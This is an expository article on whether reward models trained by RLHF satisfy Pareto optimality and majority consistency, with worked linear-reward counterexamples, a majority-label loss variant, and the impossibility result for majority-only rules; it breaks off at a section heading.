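# Reward-learning rules built to satisfy Pareto optimality and majority consistency

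## What do the Pareto and majority axioms ask of a learned reward, and how does ordinary training break them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for shaping how a language model behaves once it has learned to predict text. Annotators mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which is a function that gives each response a number. They then train the language model to produce responses with high numbers. The reward model also has to score responses that no annotator read, so it must generalise from the comparisons it was fitted to.

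The fitting step usually rests on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two responses a and b have rewards r(a) and r(b), the model puts the chance that an annotator prefers a to b at

exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

Equal rewards give a chance of one half, and a gap of ln 2, about 0.69, gives two thirds. To find the rewards that make the recorded comparisons most probable, developers minimise the Bradley–Terry loss:

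L(r) = Σ n(a, b) · ln(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses, and n(a, b) is the number of annotators who prefer a to b. Each preference adds almost nothing to the loss when the preferred response has a much higher fitted reward than the other, ln 2 when the two rewards are equal, and increasingly more as the preferred response's reward falls further below the other's.

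The statistical reading, in which annotators disagree because they make noisy guesses at a single underlying quality, fits badly when they disagree because they value different things. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that fitting one reward to such judgments is then a way of aggregating preferences, and that the training objective implicitly determines whose view prevails. Questions of this kind are the subject of social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, which Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) applied to reward learning in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They treat each annotator as a voter and each response, paired with its prompt, as a candidate. The voters' rankings of the candidates together form a profile. A learned reward turns the profile into one collective ranking,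 from highest reward to lowest, which can be judged by the same standards as the result of any vote.

### Rewards that are linear in fixed features

Ge and colleagues work with a very simple reward model. Each candidate c has a feature vector x_c, a fixed list of d numbers, and the reward is the inner product of that vector with a learned parameter vector θ:

r(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩ = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d.

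Training changes only θ and leaves the features fixed. A developer can build such a reward model by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with a single linear layer and training only that layer, so that the output of the earlier layers serves as the features. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often train the features too, so the linear model is best read as a special case that is easier to analyze.

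A linear reward cannot produce every ranking. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the smallest example: three candidates with a single feature each, at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A positive weight θ ranks them 2, 1, 0 and a negative θ ranks them 0, 1, 2. The other four possible rankings put the middle candidate first or last, which no linear reward can do. A ranking is feasible if some linear reward produces it without ties.

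The same thing happens in higher dimensions, though it is harder to see. Whether a outranks b depends on the sign of ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩, so each pair of candidates splits the space of parameter vectors along a hyperplane through the origin. Together these hyperplanes divide the space into regions, one for each feasible ranking. With m candidates and a fixed number of features, the number of regions grows no faster than a power of m, while the number of conceivable rankings is m factorial. A linear program can test whether a given ranking is feasible by searching for a θ that puts each candidate's reward at least 1 above the next one's. The program has a solution exactly when the ranking is feasible, because any θ that produces the ranking without ties can be scaled up until every gap is at least 1.

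Ge and colleagues assume that each voter ranks all the candidates, although real annotators compare only a few pairs. This is harmless for results about failure, since a method that fails with complete rankings would not do better with less information. They also assume that every voter's ranking is feasible, as if each voter had a private parameter vector. At least one feasible ranking then respects every unanimous preference, because any single voter's ranking does. So if a trained reward reverses a unanimous preference, the features are not the cause.

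### The axioms

Pareto optimality (PO) sounds like the weaker of the two axioms. It requires the learned reward to rank a above b whenever every voter does. Every standard voting rule satisfies it when any ranking can be the output. Large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous, but Halpern and colleagues defend the axiom on the grounds that a procedure that violates it ignores the strongest signal of agreement voters can send. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, find it more natural when the voters are a handful of written principles, as in training methods that judge responses against a constitution. If those principles are helpfulness and low toxicity, a violation means that a response gets a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

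The remaining axioms concern majorities. The majority graph has a point for each candidate and an arrow from a to b whenever more than half of the voters prefer a to b. It can contain cycles even though each voter is consistent. For example, if three voters have the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a, and c > a > b, then majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. When there are no cycles and no ties, the arrows give a single ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair. Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) requires a rule to output that ranking whenever it exists and is feasible.

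The feasibility clause is needed because a linear reward cannot always match the majority's preferences. Ge and colleagues construct an example in three dimensions with seven candidates. Six lie on the coordinate axes, one unit from the origin in each direction, and the seventh, s, is at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Three voters have parameter vectors (1, 0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 1). Each voter gives a different axis candidate a reward of 1, gives s 0.325, and gives every other candidate at most 0.2. So every voter ranks s second, and s beats each other candidate by at least two votes to one. The majority graph has no cycle and puts s on top, but no linear reward can rank s above all the others. A linear reward with parameters θ gives s a quarter of θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃, which is at most three quarters of the largest parameter in absolute value, and one of the axis candidates always gets that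 largest absolute value in full.

In this example s is a Condorcet winner, a candidate that a majority prefers to each other candidate taken one at a time. Condorcet consistency requires ranking such a candidate first, which is sometimes impossible with a linear reward. Majority consistency is weaker, requiring the output to rank a candidate first when more than half of the voters do. Such a candidate is always a Condorcet winner, but s shows that a Condorcet winner may be nobody's first choice. If voters' rankings are feasible, majority consistency can always be satisfied, because the ranking of any voter who puts the majority's candidate first is a feasible ranking that satisfies it.

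A unanimous preference is also a majority preference, so whenever the majority ranking exists, it respects every unanimous pair, and a rule that outputs it satisfies PO on that profile. When the majority graph has cycles or its ranking is infeasible, PMC imposes no requirement, but PO still applies. The output of a majority-only rule (called a C1 rule in social choice theory) depends only on the majority graph, so a 51 per cent majority counts the same as a unanimous one. Bradley–Terry training is not majority-only, because the counts n(a, b) enter its loss directly.

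### The failure theorem

Ge and colleagues consider every rule that replaces ln(1 + exp(x)) in the formula above with some loss function ℓ(x) and picks the linear reward with the smallest total loss. They prove that such a rule fails both PO and PMC if ℓ takes some value below ℓ(0) (inf ℓ < ℓ(0)) and is either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions, as do the standard hinge and exponential losses. The condition at zero excludes only degenerate cases, in which the zero vector minimises the loss, all rewards tie, and any ranking counts as the output.

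A rule fails an axiom here if it violates the axiom for some set of candidates and some profile. The PO failure depends on the linear restriction. If each candidate could have any reward, the Bradley–Terry fit would rank candidates by their average share of votes against the others, as the Borda count does, and would respect unanimity.

The proof is a construction, and with the Bradley–Terry loss one can follow it in numbers. Start with three candidates, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Two thirds of the voters rank them a, b, c and one third rank them c, b, a. For a single pair on which two thirds agree, the loss is smallest when the gap in reward is 0.69, since that is the gap at which the model predicts a two-thirds preference. Three pairs cannot all have this gap, because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two. The best compromise spaces the candidates evenly. This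 is where convexity comes in: for a fixed distance between a and c, a convex loss is never smaller with b off-centre than with b halfway. If t is the gap between neighbours, the loss is smallest when

1/(1 + exp(−t)) + 1/(1 + exp(−2t)) = 4/3,

which gives t ≈ 0.47. The rewards are then about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. Since r(a) = 2θ₁ + θ₂ and r(b) = θ₁ + θ₂, a reward for a that is exactly twice the reward for b forces θ₂ to be zero. The optimal parameter vector is about (0.47, 0).

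Each candidate now gets a nearby copy, with a′ = (2 − e, 1), b′ = (1 − e, 1) and c′ = (−e, e/2), where e is a small positive number. The majority voters follow the direction (1, 3) and the minority voters follow (−1, 0). From best to worst, the majority ranks the six candidates a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the minority ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. The two groups disagree on fourteen of the fifteen pairs and agree only that c′ is better than c.

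If e were exactly zero, each copy would sit on its original. Every one of the old comparisons would occur four times, the three pairs of twins would add a constant, and the optimum would still be (0.47, 0). The optimum moves continuously as e grows from zero, so for small e it stays close by. Near (0.47, 0) the reward of c′ is about −0.47e, which is below the reward of c, namely 0. Training has reversed the one preference that all the voters share. With e = 0.1, a tenth of the distance between a and b, the optimum is about (0.42, 0.09):

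| Candidate | Features | Reward for the majority, direction (1, 3) | Reward for the minority, direction (−1, 0) | Fitted Bradley–Terry reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fitted reward ranks all fourteen disputed pairs as the majority does and misranks only the unanimous pair. It violates PMC as well as PO, because the majority's ranking is feasible (the direction (1, 3) produces it) but differs from the fitted ranking. The same construction works for other convex losses, with the size of the majority and the position of c′ chosen to suit the loss.

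The published proof contains a slip at this point. It gives the majority's direction as (1, 1) and places c′ at (−e, δe), with δ between 0 and 1. Under (1, 1) the reward of c′ is −(1 − δ)e, which is negative, so those voters would rank c above c′ and there would be no unanimous preference to violate. The paper's footnote lists the same quantity with the opposite sign. Nasipuri and colleagues observe that the proof's parameter vector is incorrect and can be corrected. Replacing it with (1, K), where K is larger than 1/δ, fixes the error; here δ is one half, so K = 3 is large enough. The rest of the proof still holds, because the loss depends on the voters only through their rankings, and (1, K) produces the intended rankings.

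The reversed pair in the example are near-copies, and the error in reward is small. But Halpern and colleagues point out that the later stage of RLHF can magnify a small gap, because it shifts the language model's output exponentially towards higher rewards. When that shift is set to be strong, a slight difference in reward moves a lot of probability.

Real votes also provide some evidence. Nasipuri and colleagues fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward to data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which people in groups of five each ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic for deliberation. Using 500 topics at a time and 768 features per statement, they found that the fitted reward reversed 2.24 per cent of the unanimous pairs and 22.71 per cent of the pairs with a smaller majority. These reversals may have causes other than the effect in the theorem. Real voters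 need not have feasible rankings, and comparisons among four statements on each of 500 topics can point in up to 1,500 independent directions, about twice the number of features, so perhaps no linear reward could have satisfied them all.

### Why a convex loss gives up a unanimous pair

If there were only one voter, with a linear preference, Bradley–Terry training could point θ in the voter's direction and keep increasing its length. Every term of the loss would then shrink towards zero, even for pairs of very similar candidates, because a long θ turns a small difference vector into a large gap in reward.

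This option disappears when some voters prefer a to b and others b to a, because the loss then contains both ln(1 + exp(−⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩)) and ln(1 + exp(⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩)). One of these terms grows without bound as θ gets longer, unless θ is orthogonal to x_a − x_b. Hollender and Kraiczy observe that once the disputed differences span the whole feature space, no nonzero θ is orthogonal to all of them, so the disputes together implicitly limit the size of θ. They compare this limit to a budget. Pairs of candidates that lie far apart, and directions in which many comparisons point, have more influence on how the budget is allocated.

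A single voter and an explicit limit on the length of θ are enough to produce the effect. In one instance of the paper's construction, the voter's direction is (0.5, 1), the candidates are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1), and θ must have length one. The voter's rewards are 0.5 for a, 0.05 for c and 0 for b, so the voter ranks c above b. Because b and c almost coincide, the vectors from them to a are both long and point nearly along the first axis, so putting θ close to that axis lowers the loss on both comparisons. The vector between b and c is so short that the loss on that comparison stays near ln 2 wherever θ points. The total loss is lowest at about θ = (1.00, 0.05), where c has a reward of about −0.1 and falls below b, contrary to the voter's ranking.

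In the six-candidate example, the limit comes from the two camps. For the reward of c′ to equal or exceed that of c, θ₂ has to be at least twice θ₁. With voters counted as fractions of the whole, the loss on the three original comparisons is 1.927 at the unconstrained optimum and 1.939 at the best vector that meets this condition. The difference is about 0.012, or 0.048 once the copies have made each comparison occur four times. The unanimous pair adds only a single comparison, whose difference vector has a length of about 1.1e, while the disputed differences between the original candidates have lengths from 1 to 2.2. Any reduction in loss from ranking the unanimous pair correctly shrinks in proportion to e, but the 0.048 increase does not, so for small enough e, reversing the pair always gives a lower total loss.

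The account also predicts that the problem should disappear with three candidates that do not lie on one line in the plane, because a linear reward can then set every gap freely. Hollender and Kraiczy note that a finite Bradley–Terry optimum on complete data satisfies PO in this case. One more candidate is enough to break it, since they tighten the construction to four by copying a single point. Richer reward models do not remove the difficulty by themselves. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that PO can still fail with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and with small neural networks whose parameters are bounded. In all of these cases, a comparison's weight depends on the distance between the two responses in feature space and the number of comparisons that point the same way, neither of which measures how many voters agree.

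## What changes when the loss counts majorities instead of individual votes?

The Bradley–Terry loss contains one term for every vote, so a pair that five annotators compare enters the sum five times. Ge and colleagues study a variant in which each pair enters only once, in the direction that the majority prefers:

L_maj(r) = Σ M(a, b) · ℓ(r(b) − r(a)).

M(a, b) is 1 if more than half of the voters prefer a to b and 0 otherwise. The sum and the loss function ℓ are as before. How this change affects the learned ranking depends on how freely the reward model can set its rewards.

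### Rewards that can take any value

Suppose that every candidate has its own reward, which training can set without regard to any features. One formula then covers both ways of counting. Let w(a, b) be the weight in the data for a over b, scaled so that w(a, b) + w(b, a) = 1 for every pair. In ordinary training, w(a, b) is the share of voters who prefer a to b. With majority labels it is M(a, b), and a tied pair can have a weight of one half in each direction. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to r(a) to zero gives

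Σ 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))) = Σ w(a, b),

where both sums run over every candidate b other than a. Each term on the left is the model's probability that a beats b, so the left side is the number of contests that the fitted rewards predict a will win. The right side is the number that a wins in the data. If r(a) is greater than r(c), then a has a better predicted chance than c against every third candidate, and a better than even chance against c itself. So a candidate with a higher reward has more predicted wins, and therefore more wins in the data. The rewards rank the candidates by their totals on the right.

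In ordinary training, that total is the average number of candidates that a voter ranks below *a*. The Borda count ranks candidates by the same number. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell first proved that Bradley–Terry training reproduces the Borda ranking, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) contains a separate proof. With majority labels, the total is the number of other candidates that *a* beats by majority, which is its Copeland score. Xiao, Shi and colleagues derive both results from the condition above in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025).

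The two scores can rank different options first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people voting on colours. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red beats green by five votes to none, and blue beats both red and green by three votes to two. Adding up the votes gives Borda scores of 7 for red, 2 for green and 6 for blue. Blue is the first choice of a majority, but ordinary training gives red the highest reward.

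| Colour | Borda score | Reward from vote shares | Copeland score | Reward from majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 0.62 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | 6 | 0.31 | 2 | 1.76 |
| Green | 2 | −0.93 | 0 | −1.76 |

The rewards in each column add up to zero, and the last column includes a small penalty, explained below. With the vote-share rewards, the model predicts that a voter prefers red to blue 58 per cent of the time, although only 40 per cent of the voters do. The votes on green cause this error. Everyone prefers red to green, but only three voters prefer blue to green, and red's extra wins lift it above blue. If green were not an option, ordinary training would put blue ahead by ln 1.5, about 0.41. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives a similar three-response example, in which ordinary training leads the language model to always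 produce the same response, which is not the Condorcet winner.

### Why majority labels need a penalty

Without a penalty, the majority-label loss has no minimum on the colour profile. Blue has two wins, so a minimum would require its two predicted win probabilities to add up to 2, but each is below 1 for any finite rewards. Training can therefore always reduce the loss by raising blue's reward further. The same happens whenever the candidates divide into two groups and each member of one group beats each member of the other, because raising the rewards of the whole winning group always lowers the loss. A Condorcet winner forms such a group by itself, so no profile with a majority ranking of two or more candidates has a finite optimum. These are the profiles to which PMC applies.

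Xiao and colleagues take a finite optimum for granted, since their proof starts from the condition that the derivatives are zero. A quadratic penalty closes this gap. Adding (λ/2) · Σ r(a)² to the loss, with any positive λ, makes very large rewards expensive and guarantees a single finite minimum. The condition for the minimum becomes

Σ 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))) + λ · r(a) = Copeland score of a.

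The new term also increases with r(a), so the ordering argument still holds, and the rewards rank the candidates by Copeland score whatever the value of λ. Reducing λ from 0.1, the value used in the table, to 0.01 moves the rewards of blue and green out to about 3.4 and −3.4 but leaves the ranking unchanged.

PO and PMC now follow from properties of the Copeland score. If every voter prefers a to b, then any voter who prefers b to a third candidate k must also prefer a to k, so a beats every third candidate that b beats. Since a also beats b, its score is higher by at least one. (Xiao and colleagues prove only that b's score is never higher than a's, which allows a tie.) For PMC, if the majority graph gives a ranking of m candidates, the top candidate beats m − 1 others, the next beats m − 2, and so on down to 0, so the scores are all different and reproduce the ranking. A Condorcet winner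 has the highest possible score and no other candidate can match it, so Condorcet consistency and majority consistency hold too.

When majorities form a cycle, the fitted rewards still follow the Copeland scores, which may tie. In a three-candidate cycle, each candidate has one win, so all three have a reward of zero and none ranks above another.

The derivation relies on every pair having the same total weight. Real data sets omit most pairs, and a penalty can then put a pair in the wrong order. Suppose that a beats b, that b beats each of four other candidates, and that the data contain no other comparisons. With λ = 1, the fitted reward is 0.62 for b and 0.52 for a, even though a beat b, because b's four wins raise its reward more than a's single win raises a's. A smaller λ restores the right order here because the labels do not conflict.

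### One annotator for each pair

Finding a majority requires several votes on each pair, and developers often pay for only one. Xiao and colleagues use this to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite violating many axioms in theory. They assume that exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses. Different annotators may label different pairs, and the labels may contain cycles, even when they all come from one person. Every vote share is then 0 or 1, so the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is identical to the majority-label loss. They conclude that standard RLHF satisfies PMC and Condorcet consistency under this assumption. As evidence that the assumption is realistic, they cite a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues, in which each annotator ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and they note that adding a second annotator for each comparison would double the cost.

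The theorem concerns the recorded labels, though, not the preferences of the population that the annotators come from. When a comparison has only one label, Xiao and colleagues count that label as the majority and do not propose a way to estimate the population's majority. If one annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, the "majority ranking" is that annotator's ranking, and PMC requires only that the rewards reproduce it.

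The colour profile shows how far the two can differ. Suppose we draw a voter at random, independently for each of the three pairs, to label it. Red always beats green. Blue beats red with probability 0.6 and green with probability 0.6, so it beats both 36 per cent of the time. Red beats both others whenever it beats blue, which is 40 per cent of the time. In the remaining 24 per cent, the labels form a cycle. A rule that follows single labels therefore puts red first slightly more often than blue, although three out of five voters like blue best.

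Collecting more prompts does not help by itself. If the annotator for each pair is drawn at random, the expected single-label loss equals the vote-share loss for any fixed set of rewards. A reward model that shares its parameters across thousands of prompts usually cannot fit each label separately, so its training should come closer to minimising that expected loss. This brings back the tendency to follow the Borda count. Xiao and colleagues' explanation is therefore strongest for a model flexible enough to memorise its labels, which developers do not want for scoring new responses.

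Their assumption also does not guarantee PO. If one annotator prefers y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₃ to y₁, the fitted rewards are all equal, even though every recorded comparison between y₁ and y₂ favours y₁. No ranking could agree with all three labels, so this failure is due more to the labels than to the training method.

For data with several annotators per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend the majority-label loss, which they call Copeland RLHF. They prove that it satisfies PO, PMC, majority consistency and Condorcet consistency when rankings are complete and rewards are chosen freely. They present this as a cleaner result than that of Ge and colleagues, who designed a more complicated rule to obtain PO and PMC together. But Ge and colleagues solve a different problem, because they require a linear reward, which can score a response that no annotator has seen. A reward chosen freely for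 each candidate gives no information about any other candidate. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal needs many more annotators and labels.

Majority labels also discard the size of the majority, which the ordinary loss keeps. Suppose three voters prefer y₁ and two prefer y₂. Ordinary training gives y₁ a reward that is 0.41 higher, and a language model that produces responses in proportion to exp(r) would then produce y₁ 60 per cent of the time, matching its share of the vote. Xiao and colleagues call this property preference matching and prove that ordinary training satisfies it whenever some distribution over responses can match all the vote shares. They consider it a minimal requirement, because a model that always produces the majority's choice ignores the other two voters. With majority labels, the reward gap depends only on the penalty λ. At λ = 0.1 the gap is 2.13, so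 the model would produce y₁ 89 per cent of the time, whether the vote was three to two or five to none.

### Linear rewards

A linear reward has only d adjustable numbers, usually far fewer than there are candidates. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to θ to zero now gives d conditions, which can be written together as

Σ (predicted wins of a − actual wins of a) · x_a = 0,

where the sum runs over all candidates. If the feature vectors are linearly independent, the only solution is for every difference to be zero, and the Copeland ranking follows as before. Otherwise one candidate's excess of predicted wins can cancel another's shortfall. The rewards no longer have to match any candidate's own total, and the Copeland ranking may not be feasible anyway.

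Ge and colleagues prove that a linear rule that minimises the majority-label loss still satisfies PMC if ℓ is nondecreasing and takes some value below ℓ(0). Unlike their theorem on the failure of ordinary training, this result does not involve convexity.

The proof compares the total loss of the majority ranking with that of every other ranking. Suppose that ℓ is shifted so that its infimum is zero, and that the majority ranking exists and is feasible, meaning that some θ produces it without ties. For this θ, every term in the loss has a negative argument because the candidate that the majority prefers always has the higher reward. Multiplying θ by larger and larger constants preserves the ranking and makes these arguments more negative, so the total loss approaches zero. Any θ that produces a different ranking must give some pair's majority loser a reward at least as high as the winner's.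 That pair's term is at least ℓ(0), and therefore so is the total loss, so the rule must output the majority ranking.

Majority labels repair the six-candidate profile on which ordinary training reversed a unanimous preference. The direction (1, 3) produces the majority ranking, with the smallest reward gap, 0.05, between c′ and c. Scaling θ up in that direction lowers the total majority-label loss, which with the Bradley–Terry form of ℓ is about 1.10 at θ = (10, 30), 0.57 at (20, 60) and 0.007 at (100, 300). Any parameter vector that misranks a pair has a loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69, so one with a lower loss ranks every pair as the majority does.

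In ordinary training, the minority's votes limit the length of θ. Majority labels remove those votes, so θ can grow until even the small difference between c′ and c produces a large gap in reward.

Developers can also use the floor of ln 2 as a test. If the total loss is below 0.69, the ranking must be the majority ranking, even if training has not converged. The majority ranking can also have a loss above 0.69, as the value at (10, 30) shows. Training software often reports the average loss per pair, which for 1,000 pairs would have to be below about 0.0007.

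As with free rewards, the loss has no minimum when the majority ranking is feasible. Ge and colleagues therefore let a rule output any ranking that some parameter vectors produce with a loss arbitrarily close to the infimum. Using a quadratic penalty instead can give the wrong ranking, because it limits the length of θ. In Hollender and Kraiczy's single-voter example, b and c almost coincide and the voter ranks c above b. With only one voter, majority labels are the same as ordinary labels. Adding a penalty of (λ/2) · |θ|² with λ = 0.1 gives θ ≈ (1.94, 0.43), which puts c below b and violates PMC. With λ = 0.01, θ ≈ (3.3, 4.3) and the ranking is correct.

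For any finite set of candidates, the guarantee holds if λ is small enough, because the penalty on a long θ is then small and the total loss at the optimum falls below ln 2. How small λ must be depends on how close together the candidates are. Developers routinely use weight decay, which acts as a penalty of this kind, and early stopping also limits the length of θ. Either can break the guarantee without any visible change in the training curve.

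### When no feasible majority ranking exists

The theorem covers only the profiles on which PMC imposes a requirement. When majorities form a cycle, no reward can agree with all of them. Around a cycle of three candidates, the three gaps in reward sum to zero, so at least one is zero or negative. The Bradley–Terry form of the loss on those three pairs is at least 3 ln 2, about 2.08, and making θ longer increases this loss unless θ gives all three candidates the same reward. The length of θ is therefore limited again, and distances in feature space again influence which pairs the fit gets right.

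Because every prompt in the data set shares the same θ, one cycle among the responses to a single prompt is enough to stop the theorem from applying to any of the data. If three voters each choose one of the six rankings of three candidates at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or about 5.6 per cent. Xiao and colleagues cite a result from *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, even with three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. Voters with linear preferences over a few features may produce fewer cycles than these calculations suggest, because they cannot hold every possible ranking.

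The majority ranking can also exist without being feasible, as in the seven-candidate example of Ge and colleagues, where it puts s first. Minimising the majority-label loss in its Bradley–Terry form on that profile gives θ ≈ (4.1, 2.5, 1.1). The candidates on the first and second positive axes then have rewards of 4.1 and 2.5. The Condorcet winner s comes third with a reward of 1.9, even though it beats both of them by majority.

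The trained reward goes against the majority on two pairs, but the first voter's ranking is feasible and goes against it on only one, by placing one axis candidate above s. Majority labels change what each pair contributes to the loss, but the loss is still not a count of disagreements. The convex loss also depends on the size of each error, and here training reverses two pairs by moderate amounts to make the other gaps larger.

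### What a developer has to change

The majority-label loss is appealing in practice because it leaves the training procedure unchanged. A developer counts the votes on each pair, replaces them with a single label, and runs the same gradient-based optimiser. The loss remains convex for linear rewards if ℓ is convex, and the same code can train a neural reward model. Each pair contributes one term instead of one per vote, so each pass through the data takes less computation. Xiao and colleagues observe that some studies assume developers of deployed models already combine several annotators' labels in this way.

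The evidence for the method is mathematical so far. Neither Ge and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues trained a reward model on real annotations with majority labels and compared it with a standard one. The saving in computation does not imply that fewer votes are needed, since a majority of 51 per cent is much harder to identify than one of 90 per cent. When rewards are linear, Ge and colleagues prove that no rule that uses only majorities, including this one, can guarantee Pareto optimality.

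## Why can no rule that sees only majorities respect unanimous preferences?

Ge and colleagues prove that, with linear rewards, every majority-only rule violates Pareto optimality on some profile, whether or not the rule minimises a loss. The result depends on the linear restriction, because the Copeland rule is majority-only and satisfies Pareto optimality when it can output any ranking.

Candidate a covers candidate b if a beats b by majority and also beats every candidate that b beats. If all voters prefer a to b, then a covers b, but a can also cover b when every majority is only three to two. The majority graph therefore shows which pairs might be unanimous, but not which ones are. Brandt, Geist and Harrenstein (2016) prove in *A note on the McKelvey uncovered set and Pareto optimality* that the uncovered candidates are exactly those that must be Pareto optimal given only the majority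 graph.

In ordinary voting, a rule that uses only majorities can respect every unanimous preference by ranking each candidate above all those it covers. The Copeland ranking does this because a candidate always has a higher score than any candidate it covers. With linear rewards, there may be no feasible ranking that respects all the covering pairs. A majority-only rule must then violate at least one of them, with no way to tell from the majorities whether the voters were unanimous on it.

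### Nine candidates in four dimensions

Ge and colleagues build an instance in which this happens. Four candidates, P1 to P4, lie at the positive unit vectors, so that P1 is at (1, 0, 0, 0). Four more, N1 to N4, lie at the negative unit vectors, and a ninth, Z, is at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5). Five voters produce the following majority graph:

- Z beats all eight other candidates.
- Every P beats every N.
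- P1 beats P2 and P3, P2 beats P3 and P4, P3 beats P4, and P4 beats P1.
- Each result among the Ns is the reverse of the corresponding result among the Ps, so N2 beats N1.

Z is a Condorcet winner, and it covers every other candidate because nothing beats it. But no linear reward without ties can rank Z first, for the same reason that none can rank s first in the seven-candidate example. Z's reward is at most four fifths of the largest absolute value among the parameters, and one of the other eight candidates has a reward equal to that full value. Z lies inside the solid whose corners are the other eight candidates, and a linear reward is always highest at a corner.

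Some candidate must therefore rank above Z, and the proof must show that the voters might have unanimously preferred Z to that candidate, whichever it is. No single profile can show this for every candidate, as one could in ordinary voting, because the voters' rankings must be feasible and every feasible ranking places something above Z. McGarvey's theorem, restated in *What majority decisions are possible*, shows that any majority graph can arise from some set of voters, but those voters may need rankings that no linear reward produces. Ge and colleagues instead give four profiles of feasible rankings, all with the same majority graph.

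### One majority graph, four sets of votes

Every voter in the four profiles ranks one P first, Z second, then the other three Ps, and then the Ns in the reverse order of the Ps. A parameter vector with entries 1, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 produces such a ranking. The four Ps get these entries as rewards, Z gets 0.26, and the Ns get the negatives of the entries. Rearranging the entries changes the order of the Ps.

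In the first profile, no voter ranks P1 first:

| Voter | Parameter vector | Top five candidates, best first |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.15, 1, 0.10, 0.05) | P2, Z, P1, P3, P4 |
| B | (0.15, 0.10, 1, 0.05) | P3, Z, P1, P2, P4 |
| C | (0.05, 0.15, 1, 0.10) | P3, Z, P2, P4, P1 |
| D | (0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 1) | P4, Z, P1, P2, P3 |
| E | (0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 1) | P4, Z, P1, P2, P3 |

The votes match the majority graph. B, D and E prefer P1 to P2, while A, D and E prefer both P1 and P2 to P3. A, B and C prefer both P2 and P3 to P4. C, D and E prefer P4 to P1, which completes the cycle. Each majority is three to two. Every voter reverses the order for the Ns, so the majorities among the Ns mirror those among the Ps. All five voters prefer every P to every N.

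Z beats P2 by four votes to one, and P3 and P4 by three to two. All five voters prefer Z to P1, so a rule that ranks P1 above Z violates Pareto optimality on this profile.

The other three profiles do the same for P2, P3 and P4. The votes for and against Z are the only ones needed to tell the four apart:

| Z against | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 | Profile 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | **5–0** | 3–2 | 3–2 | 3–2 |
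| P2 | 4–1 | **5–0** | 3–2 | 3–2 |
| P3 | 3–2 | 3–2 | **5–0** | 4–1 |
| P4 | 3–2 | 4–1 | 4–1 | **5–0** |

A majority-only rule has the same output on all four profiles. If that output ranks P1 above Z, it violates Pareto optimality on profile 1, and the same holds for each other P on its corresponding profile. If the output ranks any N above Z, it violates Pareto optimality on all four profiles, because every voter prefers Z to every N.

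The violation also affects first place in the ranking. The output's first-ranked candidate cannot be Z, so on one of the four profiles it is a candidate that all five voters consider worse than Z. Majority-only rules would therefore fail even a weaker axiom that protected only first place. First place matters most in RLHF, because the language model learns to produce the responses with the highest rewards.

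Minimizing the Bradley–Terry form of the majority-label loss on this graph gives θ ≈ (2.78, 2.78, 1.87, 1.87). Z has a reward of 1.86 and ranks fifth, just below P3 and P4, so the trained reward reverses a unanimous preference in all four profiles.

### A version without a cycle

In the graph that Ge and colleagues published for their construction, P1 beats P2, P2 beats P3, P3 beats P4 and P4 beats P1. This cycle means there is no majority ranking, although they say that one exists but is infeasible. The proof never uses that claim, so the theorem stands.

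A small change makes the description true as well. Let each P beat every higher-numbered P, with the Ns again reversed. To make Z unanimously better than a given P, take three voters who each rank a different one of the other three Ps first, then Z, then the remaining Ps in numerical order. Only the voter who ranks P3 first can prefer P3 to P1, for example, so at least two of the three voters agree with the graph on every pair of Ps. Z beats each P by at least two votes to one, and beats the chosen P by three to none. Majority-only rules therefore fail even with just three voters and majorities that are perfectly consistent with each other.

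This example needs four dimensions. With only three Ps and votes of this form, no P could be unanimously worse than Z. The other two would have to share all the first places, so one of them would have at least half, and Z could not beat it by majority. With four Ps, three can share the first places, so none needs to have half.

### Why Pareto optimality would have been enough

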